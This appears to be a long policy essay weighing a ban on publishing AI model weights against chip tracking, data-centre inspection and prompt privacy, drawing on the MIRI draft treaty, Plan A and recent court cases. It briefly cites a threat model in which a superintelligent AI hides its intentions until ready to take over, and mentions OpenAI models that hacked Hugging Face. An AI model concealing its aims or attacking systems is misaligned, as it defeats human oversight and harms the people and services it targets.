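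Governments have already pressured Apple to remove apps for other reasons. In 2019 it removed a map that Hong Kong protesters used to avoid the police, after criticism in Chinese state media. In October 2025 it removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration officers, at the request of the US Justice Department. Neither government had to search anybody's phone, because Apple controls which apps are available. A mandatory lock on PCs would create more companies that decide what computers may run, and governments could pressure them in the same way.

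Most PCs already have the parts for a lock. Secure Boot checks signatures when the machine starts, but owners can usually switch it off or install a free operating system such as Linux. A government would have to forbid both. It would also have to deal with the unlocked computers people already own, and those who wanted banned models would keep theirs longest. If every new PC had a lock and owners retired a fifth of the unlocked ones each year, about a third of the unlocked ones would still be in use after five years and a tenth after ten.

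Programmers, scientists and security researchers would need exemptions, because their work requires running unapproved programs. An official would have to decide who qualifies and keep a register of them. The people on it would be those most able to run a banned model. Everyone else would lose the right to write a program for their own computer without permission. A possession offence enforced by warrants would let more copies survive, but the state would not search or restrict anyone in either group without evidence against that person.

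## Tracking chips and data centres instead of files

A government that doesn't want to search or lock home computers could track AI chips instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them. If nobody can gather that many without a regulator noticing, nobody can secretly train a new model, and police have no stray copies of it to look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, sets out a draft treaty based on this idea. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project usually known as Plan A, takes a similar approach. Both proposals would leave home computers alone at first, but training gets cheaper every year, so the limits may not spare them for long.

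### Why chips are easier to find than files

AI chips are easier to track than model files because very few companies can make them, while anyone can copy a file. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, and few companies own large numbers of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore lists the amount and location of computing power among the things that inspectors could check now or soon.

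Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, draws 700 watts. Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. The power lines needed to supply that much electricity show up in satellite pictures.

Smaller sites are much less visible. Epoch AI estimated that its public database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power in AI clusters in early 2025, and about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Smugglers have probably brought another 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues. A regulator would have to rely on company records and intelligence agencies to find most chips.

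### The MIRI draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the drafters define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. None of its fifteen articles specifically forbids publishing weights. The draft would limit training instead, so that developers had no new frontier weights to publish:

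- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may examine the code and data.
- Training with less than 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an older model further.

These limits are strict. Moonshot used about three times the maximum permitted compute to train Kimi K2. A developer could still train a model with 20 billion weights on about 8 trillion tokens under the supervision of inspectors. The agreement avoids a search for files by forbidding far more than a publication ban would, since it would also stop companies from training new closed models.

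To enforce the limits, governments would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips), bring it under inspection, and move the smaller of these clusters into larger facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster with one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

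The drafters chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster that size would take to break the rules. Their estimates assume the chips run at half their theoretical speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
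| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Someone with 16 unregistered H100s would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A single chip would take 32 years, so the drafters see no need to register it.

The word "never" applies mainly to chips that people already own. Another article would have inspectors track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared facility. Read literally, this would end private sales of new AI chips. The article might even cover gaming cards, because the definition of an AI chip includes hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI, and the draft leaves the details to an annex. The drafters probably have only data-centre chips in mind, since they suggest recognising AI chips by a kind of fast memory that gaming cards lack. The treaty would need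 to make this explicit.

### Weights that are already public

The drafters concede that governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open.

According to the draft, governments could still prevent large modifications to those models because further training also takes chips, but this is only partly true. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s could reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. Many harmful changes need far less computation. Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens, for example, takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/500 of the amount that would require approval.

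Running a large model would also remain possible. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, enough to hold Kimi K2 at 8 bits per weight or the compressed version of Kimi K3. The original Kimi K3 would need at least 20 H100s. But the limit applies to speed, not memory, so slower machines with plenty of memory, like the $100,000 set-up that users discussed on Moonshot's page, would probably fall below it.

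People could therefore go on using public models in private, which protects their privacy but threatens security if one of the models turns out to be dangerous. In 2025, before Kimi K3, Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as new training, which would require more invasive measures. A chip agreement can replace a search for files only if it begins before a developer publishes a model that is too dangerous to leave in circulation.

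### How governments would find the chips

Most of the draft's methods target companies. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from Nvidia, server makers and distributors. Inspectors would visit any site that looked suspicious. The drafters point out that every American nuclear power plant already has two resident federal inspectors, and that meat producers can't slaughter animals without an inspector on site.

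For clusters of about 100 chips or fewer, the methods are closer to police work. Officers would run sting operations, posing as buyers or sellers of chips, and monitor the black market, including repair shops. Governments could pay owners to hand over their chips. Officials would interview AI researchers, data-centre operators and ventilation technicians, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The schedule allows two years for finding the smallest clusters, although Article V requires governments to finish within 120 days. Officials who were behind schedule would be tempted to search more aggressively.

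Chips could also reveal roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore isn't in Beijing without revealing which building it is in or what it is computing. But today's chips would need new built-in software, which their owners could refuse to install. Scher and colleagues also doubt the software would withstand a determined government.

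Spying is a less obvious cost. The draft treaty lets countries demand short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year on any one country's territory, but the United States and China must both agree to each one, so either could refuse an inspection at home. Each would therefore rely on its own intelligence agencies, which the draft allows to use methods including cyber operations and signals interception. Intercepting an AI company's communications also picks up messages from its employees and customers. Intelligence agencies already do this, but the treaty would give them another reason to do it.

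Even so, chip tracking would affect far fewer people than a search for files, because hardly anyone outside companies, universities and governments owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

### When the limit reaches a home computer

The limit of 16 chips will stop working if developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same models out of reach, the limit would have to fall equally fast:

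limit after t years = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ H100-equivalents

Solving for t gives the time until the limit reaches a machine of a particular size:

t = ln(16 ÷ size of machine) ÷ ln 3

The limit would fall to a single H100 in about 2.5 years. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would fall to the level of a home computer in about 3.5 to 4.6 years. The other two rates in the table are invented to show how much it would help if progress were slower.

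| Gain in training efficiency each year | Years until one H100 | Years until a fast home computer (⅓ of an H100) | Years until a slower one (⅒ of an H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times, the draft's figure | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 times | 6.8 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 times | 15.2 | 21.2 | 27.8 |

The real dates could be earlier or later. Some improvements may work only in very large training runs, which would leave small machines further behind. But if home computers also became 1.4 times faster each year, the limit would reach them in about 2.7 to 3.5 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of normal progress.

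Even then, a home computer would need two years to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, and MIRI deliberately set its limit below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous. A government willing to allow 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, would face the same choice about 4.2 years later if progress continued at the same rate.

### Restricting research instead

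MIRI's drafters don't want to monitor consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could, and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". Instead, they would try to keep the limit from falling by restricting research that makes training more efficient. This covers better training methods, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Governments would supervise some of this research and ban the rest, and the ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the banned research.

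The draft agreement would monitor and restrict researchers. It estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in certain organisations. The drafters add that penalties may need to be severe, and that the agreement might last for decades. Scanning every computer would affect far more people but, unlike the agreement, would not stop scientists from working in their own field.

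In the United States, a ban on publishing research would be harder to defend than a ban on publishing weights, because a scientific paper is clearly speech and courts have not settled whether weights are. MIRI's drafters cite the old export controls on encryption as a precedent, an awkward choice because Daniel Bernstein challenged those controls in court. They also cite the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court never ruled on whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case.

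The restrictions might not slow progress enough either. A better training method can fit in a few pages, and researchers can pass it on in conversation or in an encrypted message. Enforcing a ban on sharing ideas therefore tempts governments to read private messages, just as enforcing a ban on sharing files does. The drafters admit that an intelligence agency could miss a handful of people working with ordinary hardware. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, governments would have 9.5 to 12.5 years before the limit reached home computers, about six to eight years more than without the restrictions, which would be useful if they had a plan for the extra time.

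### Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China find the existing chips, move them to data centres that both can audit, and agree on a limit to how capable new models may become. They raise that limit together and delay superintelligence until 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Out of every million H100s, 15,000 would stay hidden, enough to do 10²⁴ FLOP of training in about 19 hours. But a secret stock that large would most likely belong to a government, so it gives no reason to search private homes.

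Plan A treats research in the opposite way from MIRI. The blog Planned Obsolescence explains that everyone could see whatever a company's researchers can see about its training methods, while weights and customers' data would stay secret. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that regulators could still ban "egregiously dangerous" research directions and that anyone could inspect the evidence for a ban. In the discussion of that response, one co-author accepted that a larger role for government is a downside for people who expect governments to use it badly.

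Openness protects researchers' freedom to publish, but it also gives every improvement to people with small clusters. Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, accepts that the agreement would break down once academic hardware could train a dangerous model, and that preventing this entirely might require measures that seem authoritarian. Plan A proposes to finish the dangerous work within a decade or two, which may be too slow. Even with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, threefold yearly gains in training efficiency would put a model at that limit within reach of a slower home computer in about nine years. Plan A expects slower gains, partly because companies would have less reason to look for better methods if they had to share them with competitors.

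### Alexander's defence

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. In the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but denies that it involves surveillance. A few large companies would stop training such models, and nobody would check private computers for old ones. He also suspects that the ban would deprive people of little, because a model that costs $10 billion to train may be too expensive to give away.

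He compares the chip rules with American rules on drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and fill in many forms, and this has not produced a police state. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly it is regulated. The comparison works well for factories and data centres but less well for individuals. As he mentions, pharmacies record each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can search, and a similar database for chips would list everyone who owned one.

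He argues that ordinary people wouldn't be in it, because they don't buy $40,000 chips and can't easily combine the devices they do own. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to link together in secret.

This estimate holds only for today's training methods. If the computation needed for the same model fell by two-thirds each year, the share would be 0.02 to 0.04 per cent after five years, or one to two million machines if the world has 5 billion devices. Criminals have hijacked that many computers before, but for jobs such as sending spam, which don't require the machines to exchange data constantly.

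Plan A prepares for growth in consumer hardware. If production were heading for twice its current level, governments would either cap it and sell permits or have manufacturers redesign chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current rates, production would reach that point in the mid-2030s. Alexander expects buyers to pay a tax at worst, without needing a licence. But governments might have to act sooner, because the trigger is based only on the number of devices, and more efficient training would also increase the danger. The redesign could also fail, as Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did.

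### Reading what people ask

Another dispute concerns people who only use AI. Under Plan A, nearly all inference on new models would run in monitored data centres. One critic objected that governments could read everything passing through the optical taps there. If AI comes to handle business advice, engineering and political strategy, as the plan expects, this would give governments access to almost everything people do.

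Under the plan, some users would get zero data retention, meaning the AI provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. The critic replied that this would cover very little of the world's computing power. It would apply fully to at most 100,000 H100-equivalents and in a weaker, probabilistic form to 100 million, while up to 100 billion would have no such protection.

These caps are, in part, less alarming than they look. A hundred million H100-equivalents would give the world one for every 80 people, which is ample for conversation. But the fully protected tier has only one for every 80,000 people, and it would run comparatively weak models. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Even if the entire protected tier were in the United States, it would be only 0.002 per cent of that cap.

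The critic's other, more serious complaint is about enforcement. If either country breaks the rules on developing AI, the other can destroy its computing capacity, but a government that quietly starts keeping prompts faces no comparable penalty. The plan also has no settled procedure for deciding what data-centre monitors may look for. The two governments would have to negotiate this, and neither would have much reason to insist on privacy for the other's citizens.

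One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance could easily be worse without the agreement, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more zero-retention computing and no ban on open weights. Another commenter expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if the ban were dropped. The author agreed this would probably happen eventually, but hoped defences would by then be good enough to prevent the worst. If so, governments could adopt the chip controls without a publication ban and decide about open weights separately.

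Some readers defended the ban, arguing that governments can already demand records from AI companies and that few people run their own models. The critic answered that open weights also let smaller companies offer private services to people who own no special hardware. Alexander is right that the ban wouldn't require anyone to inspect a home computer. But he considers the ban separately from the monitoring of data centres, and with both in place, people could use strong new models only in data centres that governments can tap.

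### Checking a data centre without reading prompts

Inspectors don't have to read anybody's prompts to enforce a limit on training. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so connecting them with slow cables can make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also check samples of the work. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* works roughly like this:

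1. Taps on the data centre's network record evidence of what the chips are doing.
2. The operator commits to a record of the work, so that it can't change the record later.
3. The inspectors pick some entries at random.
4. Computers with no outside connection repeat that work and check whether the results match.

If a fraction p of the entries is false, the chance that n random checks will catch at least one is

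chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of entries are false, 500 checks give a 99.3 per cent chance of detection, whether the data centre handled a million requests that day or a billion. Inspectors' computers could therefore detect cheating by processing a tiny share of the prompts, and no person would need to read them. The designers also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, as an option once the technology matures.

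The same equipment could check which models a data centre runs and what people use them for. Inspectors can identify a model by comparing its weights with a list, which needn't expose any prompts. To check its use, they would have to examine customers' requests, since nobody can otherwise tell whether a customer is asking about a vaccine or a weapon. A treaty could let inspectors monitor training and which models are running, forbid them to monitor what the models are used for, and put independent auditors in control of the equipment. Governments could later break those rules, but they would have to change the equipment or get the auditors to cooperate.

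This technology isn't ready. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is still calling for prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre. Alexander estimates that the monitoring system is one or two years away. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls built into chips to take two to five years. Until then, they would give inspectors continuous physical access, which is much harder to limit to one purpose.

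### Identity checks for people who rent chips

Someone who can't buy chips can rent them from a cloud company, so chip tracking also leads to checks on customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, US rules introduced in January 2026 alongside sales of certain chips to China require chipmakers to check their customers' identities as a bank would, and to make sure those customers do the same for their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government. A future government could turn this duty to notify into a publication ban by requiring its consent.

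The burden on ordinary people depends on how much computing power triggers a check. Training with 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 hours on one H100, which would cost $7,000 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. A rule that applied only above that amount would spare nearly all students and hobbyists. However, a determined customer could split the work among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold. Detecting this would require the companies to pool their customer records, creating a database that would threaten privacy more than any one company's files.

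A threshold designed for training would also miss people who rent chips only to run a banned model. At the same price, renting 20 H100s to run Kimi K3 for an hour would cost $50. To stop them, cloud companies would have to identify everyone who rents even a few chips, or inspect what customers load. A dissident who can't afford her own hardware would then have to show identification before using a model in private.

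## Privacy and surveillance if weights stay freely available

A publication ban would leave the most powerful new models available only from companies, so the privacy of people's questions to those models would depend on what happens to them on company servers. But free release could also reduce privacy if it led to an attack and frightened governments responded with mass surveillance.

### What happens to prompts on a company's server

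NTIA counted confidentiality among the benefits of open weights. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own or rented machines without sending its patients' or customers' data to the developer.

A copyright case shows how little control users have over chats held by a company. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles in training, and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this included chats users had marked as temporary. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says it also included chats users had deleted, which the company normally erases within 30 days. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it still held some data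 from the previous months.

On 5 January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works, but Stein found that Wang didn't have to choose the least burdensome method. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He also said the logs differed from secretly recorded phone calls because users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

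The January ruling relied on OpenAI stripping names and other identifying details from the 20 million chats, and on a protective order that limits how the plaintiffs may use them. Removing names doesn't always prevent identification, though. In 2006, AOL published 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches.

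In another case, a judge ordered the publication of one person's chats. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. On 3 December a federal judge in California rejected the company's request to keep the killer's chats sealed and allowed it to withhold little except advice on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Few people would put a murderer's privacy above her victims' interest in the truth, but the ruling could also affect other users, because OpenAI failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, chats will have less legal protection than email.

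The shooting also increased the pressure on AI companies to watch their users. OpenAI had banned the killer's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them. The company now scans chats automatically for signs of violence and notifies the police of imminent, credible threats, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. No company can scan chats with a model running on a private laptop, which protects the privacy of frightened teenagers as well as people planning to kill.

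Companies' terms of service can weaken users' rights further. A court refused to treat a defendant named Heppner's chats with Claude as confidential legal communications, partly because Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose them (National Association of Attorneys General, *AI Emerging Tech Brief*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit on similar grounds, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

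Running a model locally keeps chat transcripts from the provider and from anyone who can give the provider orders. But the transcripts are still on the user's disk unless she deletes them, so someone who seizes and unlocks her laptop can read them. The Daily Herald article, from The Washington Post, describes a review that found a dozen court cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, police or opposing parties got the transcripts from the user's own device.

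### Contracts and sealed computers

Business customers can already buy some of this protection. The 2025 order to preserve chats didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their chats to preserve. This is good evidence that such contracts can keep past chats out of a lawsuit.

But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers zero data retention to ordinary consumers, and a company can withdraw it from business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic now keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it did this because sophisticated attackers spread their work over many requests that each look harmless. OpenAI was testing a system that would detect such patterns and send the company only a narrow warning, without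 the prompts. Developers have more reason to watch the users of stronger models, so zero retention may be hardest to get for the models that a publication ban would cover.

A contract is also only a promise. Confidential computing would let the customer check it:

1. A chip in the data centre encrypts part of its memory, so that the operator's staff and other software can't read it.
2. The chip signs a statement of exactly which program is running there.
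3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the program with a version that outside experts have inspected.
4. The device encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. The program runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the prompt.

Apple has used this kind of system for its AI features since 2024, and start-ups such as Tinfoil offer it for open-weight models. A developer could do the same with a closed model, since the weights can stay secret inside the protected memory. People could therefore still have fairly private AI under a publication ban.

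The protection is weaker against the data center's owner, who has physical access to the servers. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. Users must also trust the chipmaker, which a government could order to sign a false statement. A developer that wants to catch attackers will put a detector inside the protected memory, and that detector can report some prompts to the outside. Somebody then has to decide what the detector looks for, which is the same problem as with client-side scanning.

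A sealed service would give a law firm or an ordinary consumer most of the privacy of a local model, if companies offered it to them. It would give much less privacy to a dissident whose government controls the data centre. The provider could also close her account.

The critic who objected to Plan A's monitoring of data centres also argued for local models by analogy with encryption. If many ordinary people use a privacy tool, the police can't treat using it as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to. One reader doubted that this matters much when so few people run their own models. The reader is probably right about the first benefit, which depends on widespread use, but the option to switch is valuable even if hardly anyone has taken it yet.

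### The vulnerable-world argument

Some people think that freely available models would eventually destroy more privacy than a ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom provided the general form of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology of every kind. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, devastates the civilisation that invents it.
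2. Nothing guarantees that the urn contains no black balls. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that before physicists worked it out. If anyone could make one with metal, glass and a battery, cities could not have survived.
3. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, or reliably cooperate on global problems. And people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
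4. If a black ball gives many people the power to kill on a huge scale, some of them will therefore use it.
5. To survive, the world must keep the technology out of people's hands, change their motives, or police everyone well enough to stop almost every attempt.

Bostrom illustrated such policing by imagining that everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer when it detects something suspicious. He wasn't proposing building this now, and he warned that even a system kept in reserve creates a risk that somebody will switch it on.

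Step 4 depends heavily on how many people have access. If n people could carry out an attack and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, then

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a million such people and a p of one in ten million, the chance is about 10 per cent a year. With ten million people it is 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a technology can be safe in a few hundred laboratories and disastrous on the internet. A model that let any novice start a pandemic would be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. Stopping its publication would be one way to keep it out of people's hands, and would be far less intrusive than the tags.

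The argument has several weak points. Step 2 shows that a black ball is possible, but gives no reason to think that any particular model is one. Instructions are only part of a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody, partly because it had used a harmless strain. In the formula above, a model matters only if it adds people to n, and someone who still can't grow or spread a pathogen doesn't count toward n.

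The urn metaphor also leaves out the order of inventions, which matters because a technology that would be catastrophic today might be manageable once a good enough vaccine or detector exists. Bostrom accepted this and favoured developing protective technologies first.

Another objection is that total surveillance could itself be the catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, because its people would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for another thousand. The people who run a surveillance system also have varied motives, and nothing in Bostrom's third step exempts them.

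### Whether the alternatives would be worse

Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty for MIRI "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the current path carries more of that risk. They list mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the possible uses of more capable AI, and their treaty would halt its development.

That answer is reasonable for a halt, but it doesn't apply to a ban that covers only publication. Companies would keep building stronger closed models, and governments would keep buying them. Citizens would lose the models they can run privately, even though states would still have the tools to watch them.

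One of Plan A's six authors has argued that all but one of the alternatives the group considered would be worse for surveillance. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have frontier AI, and the public could see how they train it, which would make abuse harder to hide. The author was replying to a critic who is almost certainly the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, attributes the same complaint to 1a3orn, including the image of two presidents shouting at each other.

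Competition between providers could help protect privacy. A commenter sympathetic to the plan expected companies with equally good models to compete on privacy, and European governments to check one another's data centres because they wouldn't want their own secrets read. 1a3orn doubted that foreigners would get the same protection.

Another commenter pointed out that the American government can already demand recorded chats, but generally needs a good reason to suspect wrongdoing. A permanent tap on the data centre would remove that requirement. The claim that surveillance would be worse without the plan is therefore plausible if one or two companies come to control all advanced AI, but much less plausible today, while courts limit the government's access to the logs.

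Supporters and critics also disagree about how to count a risk that nobody intends. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepted that the plan has real costs but objected to equating it with authoritarianism. Under another post, *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, a commenter replied that governments would still get the machinery to prohibit any AI they disliked, even if nobody had proposed that. The commenter allowed that this might be necessary but wanted supporters to admit the risk. It seems right to hold both sides to that standard, because free release could also lead to a crackdown that its advocates don't propose.

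### Waiting for the first attack

Scott Alexander predicted in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that governments will panic and ban open weights after the first serious attack that uses them. He still doesn't want to campaign for a ban now.

His reason is mostly political. People resent making sacrifices to prevent a disaster and then overreact once it has begun, so he would spend political effort on prevention only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, since such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. By contrast, he expects criminals with open models to start small. A wave of hacking might do billions of dollars of damage, after which governments would act. Most bioterrorists are unskilled, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed nobody. AI will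 make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough for a ban.

He also agrees with supporters of open weights that only a downloaded model truly belongs to its user, and he thinks they may be right that defenders with good models can hold off attackers.

Alexander himself gives the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack before the large one. If attempts happen at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of none in t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. If the dangerous period between a twofold and a thousandfold improvement lasts two years, the chance of no warning is 67 per cent with one attempt every five years and 14 per cent with one a year. Alexander expects attempts to become more common as they get easier,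 and hacking to alarm people anyway. The second point is stronger, since hacking is already frequent. But a government alarmed by hacking might respond by improving software security, without restricting models that are good at biology.

His approach poses a risk to privacy that he doesn't discuss. By the time of the first attack, the weights would be on thousands of private disks. Banning publication then would not remove those copies, and the government would be under pressure to find them. The surveillance objection is strongest in that situation. A ban adopted before release requires no search unless the weights leak.

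But an early ban wouldn't prevent every crackdown. The Tumbler Ridge killer used ChatGPT, a closed model, and the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were also closed. A government that reacts to an attack like these will probably demand more monitoring of hosted models, whether or not it has banned open ones. 1a3orn also expects governments to ban open weights, and to do so much too early, but sees no reason to stop opposing a ban.

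### Resilience, and what it would monitor

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the choice between a ban now and a crackdown later. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful models, with resilience, which makes society better at withstanding misuse. They argue that nonproliferation concentrates power, becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and is fragile because a single leak from a few guarded models defeats the policy. They would put defences where the harm occurs. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check who is sending the message and how many people are getting it.

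These defences involve monitoring of their own.

| Defence | What somebody has to examine | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | The sequence ordered and the customer's identity | Laboratories and companies that buy DNA |
| Patching software | Which versions of which programs a computer runs | Nearly everyone, but usually not by name |
| Detecting intruders on a network | Traffic, logins and files opened | Employees of the organisation |
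| Testing sewage for new pathogens | Genetic material from thousands of people mixed together | Whole districts, without singling anyone out |

DNA screening affects few people. Since 2009 a group of leading suppliers has compared orders with the genes of dangerous pathogens and checked who is buying. They keep the records for at least eight years, so the files reveal a lot of unpublished research, though cryptographic methods can check a sequence without showing it to the screener. But in a 2025 study led by Microsoft scientists, some screening programs missed toxins that AI had redesigned, and even updated programs missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA. To screen those, manufacturers would have to build in a lock like the ones proposed for 3D printers, though it would be on a specialised machine and not on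 people's computers.

Patching software usually reveals little about anyone, but it can become intrusive when owners don't do it and the government steps in. In April 2021 the FBI got a warrant to enter hundreds of privately owned American servers and delete a tool that hackers had left there, in most cases before the owners knew. If AI finds flaws faster than people fix them, governments will want to enter private computers more often.

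Even so, these measures together would intrude less than searching private disks for weights, and most are worth having anyway because they also work against attackers who use no AI or a closed model. Their weakness is that some are slow to deploy. A software company can send out a patch in a day, but vaccinating a population takes far longer. Resilience is therefore a convincing substitute for a ban on models that are good at hacking, but a doubtful one for a ban on models that could help a novice design a pandemic.

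### What tips the comparison

Looking only at privacy, a ban is better than free release if

(p₀ − p₁) × C × D > c × T

Here p₀ is the chance of a surveillance crackdown if weights stay free, and p₁ is the chance with a ban. The crackdown does C harm to privacy each year and lasts D years. The ban does c harm each year, including the loss of local models, and lasts T years.

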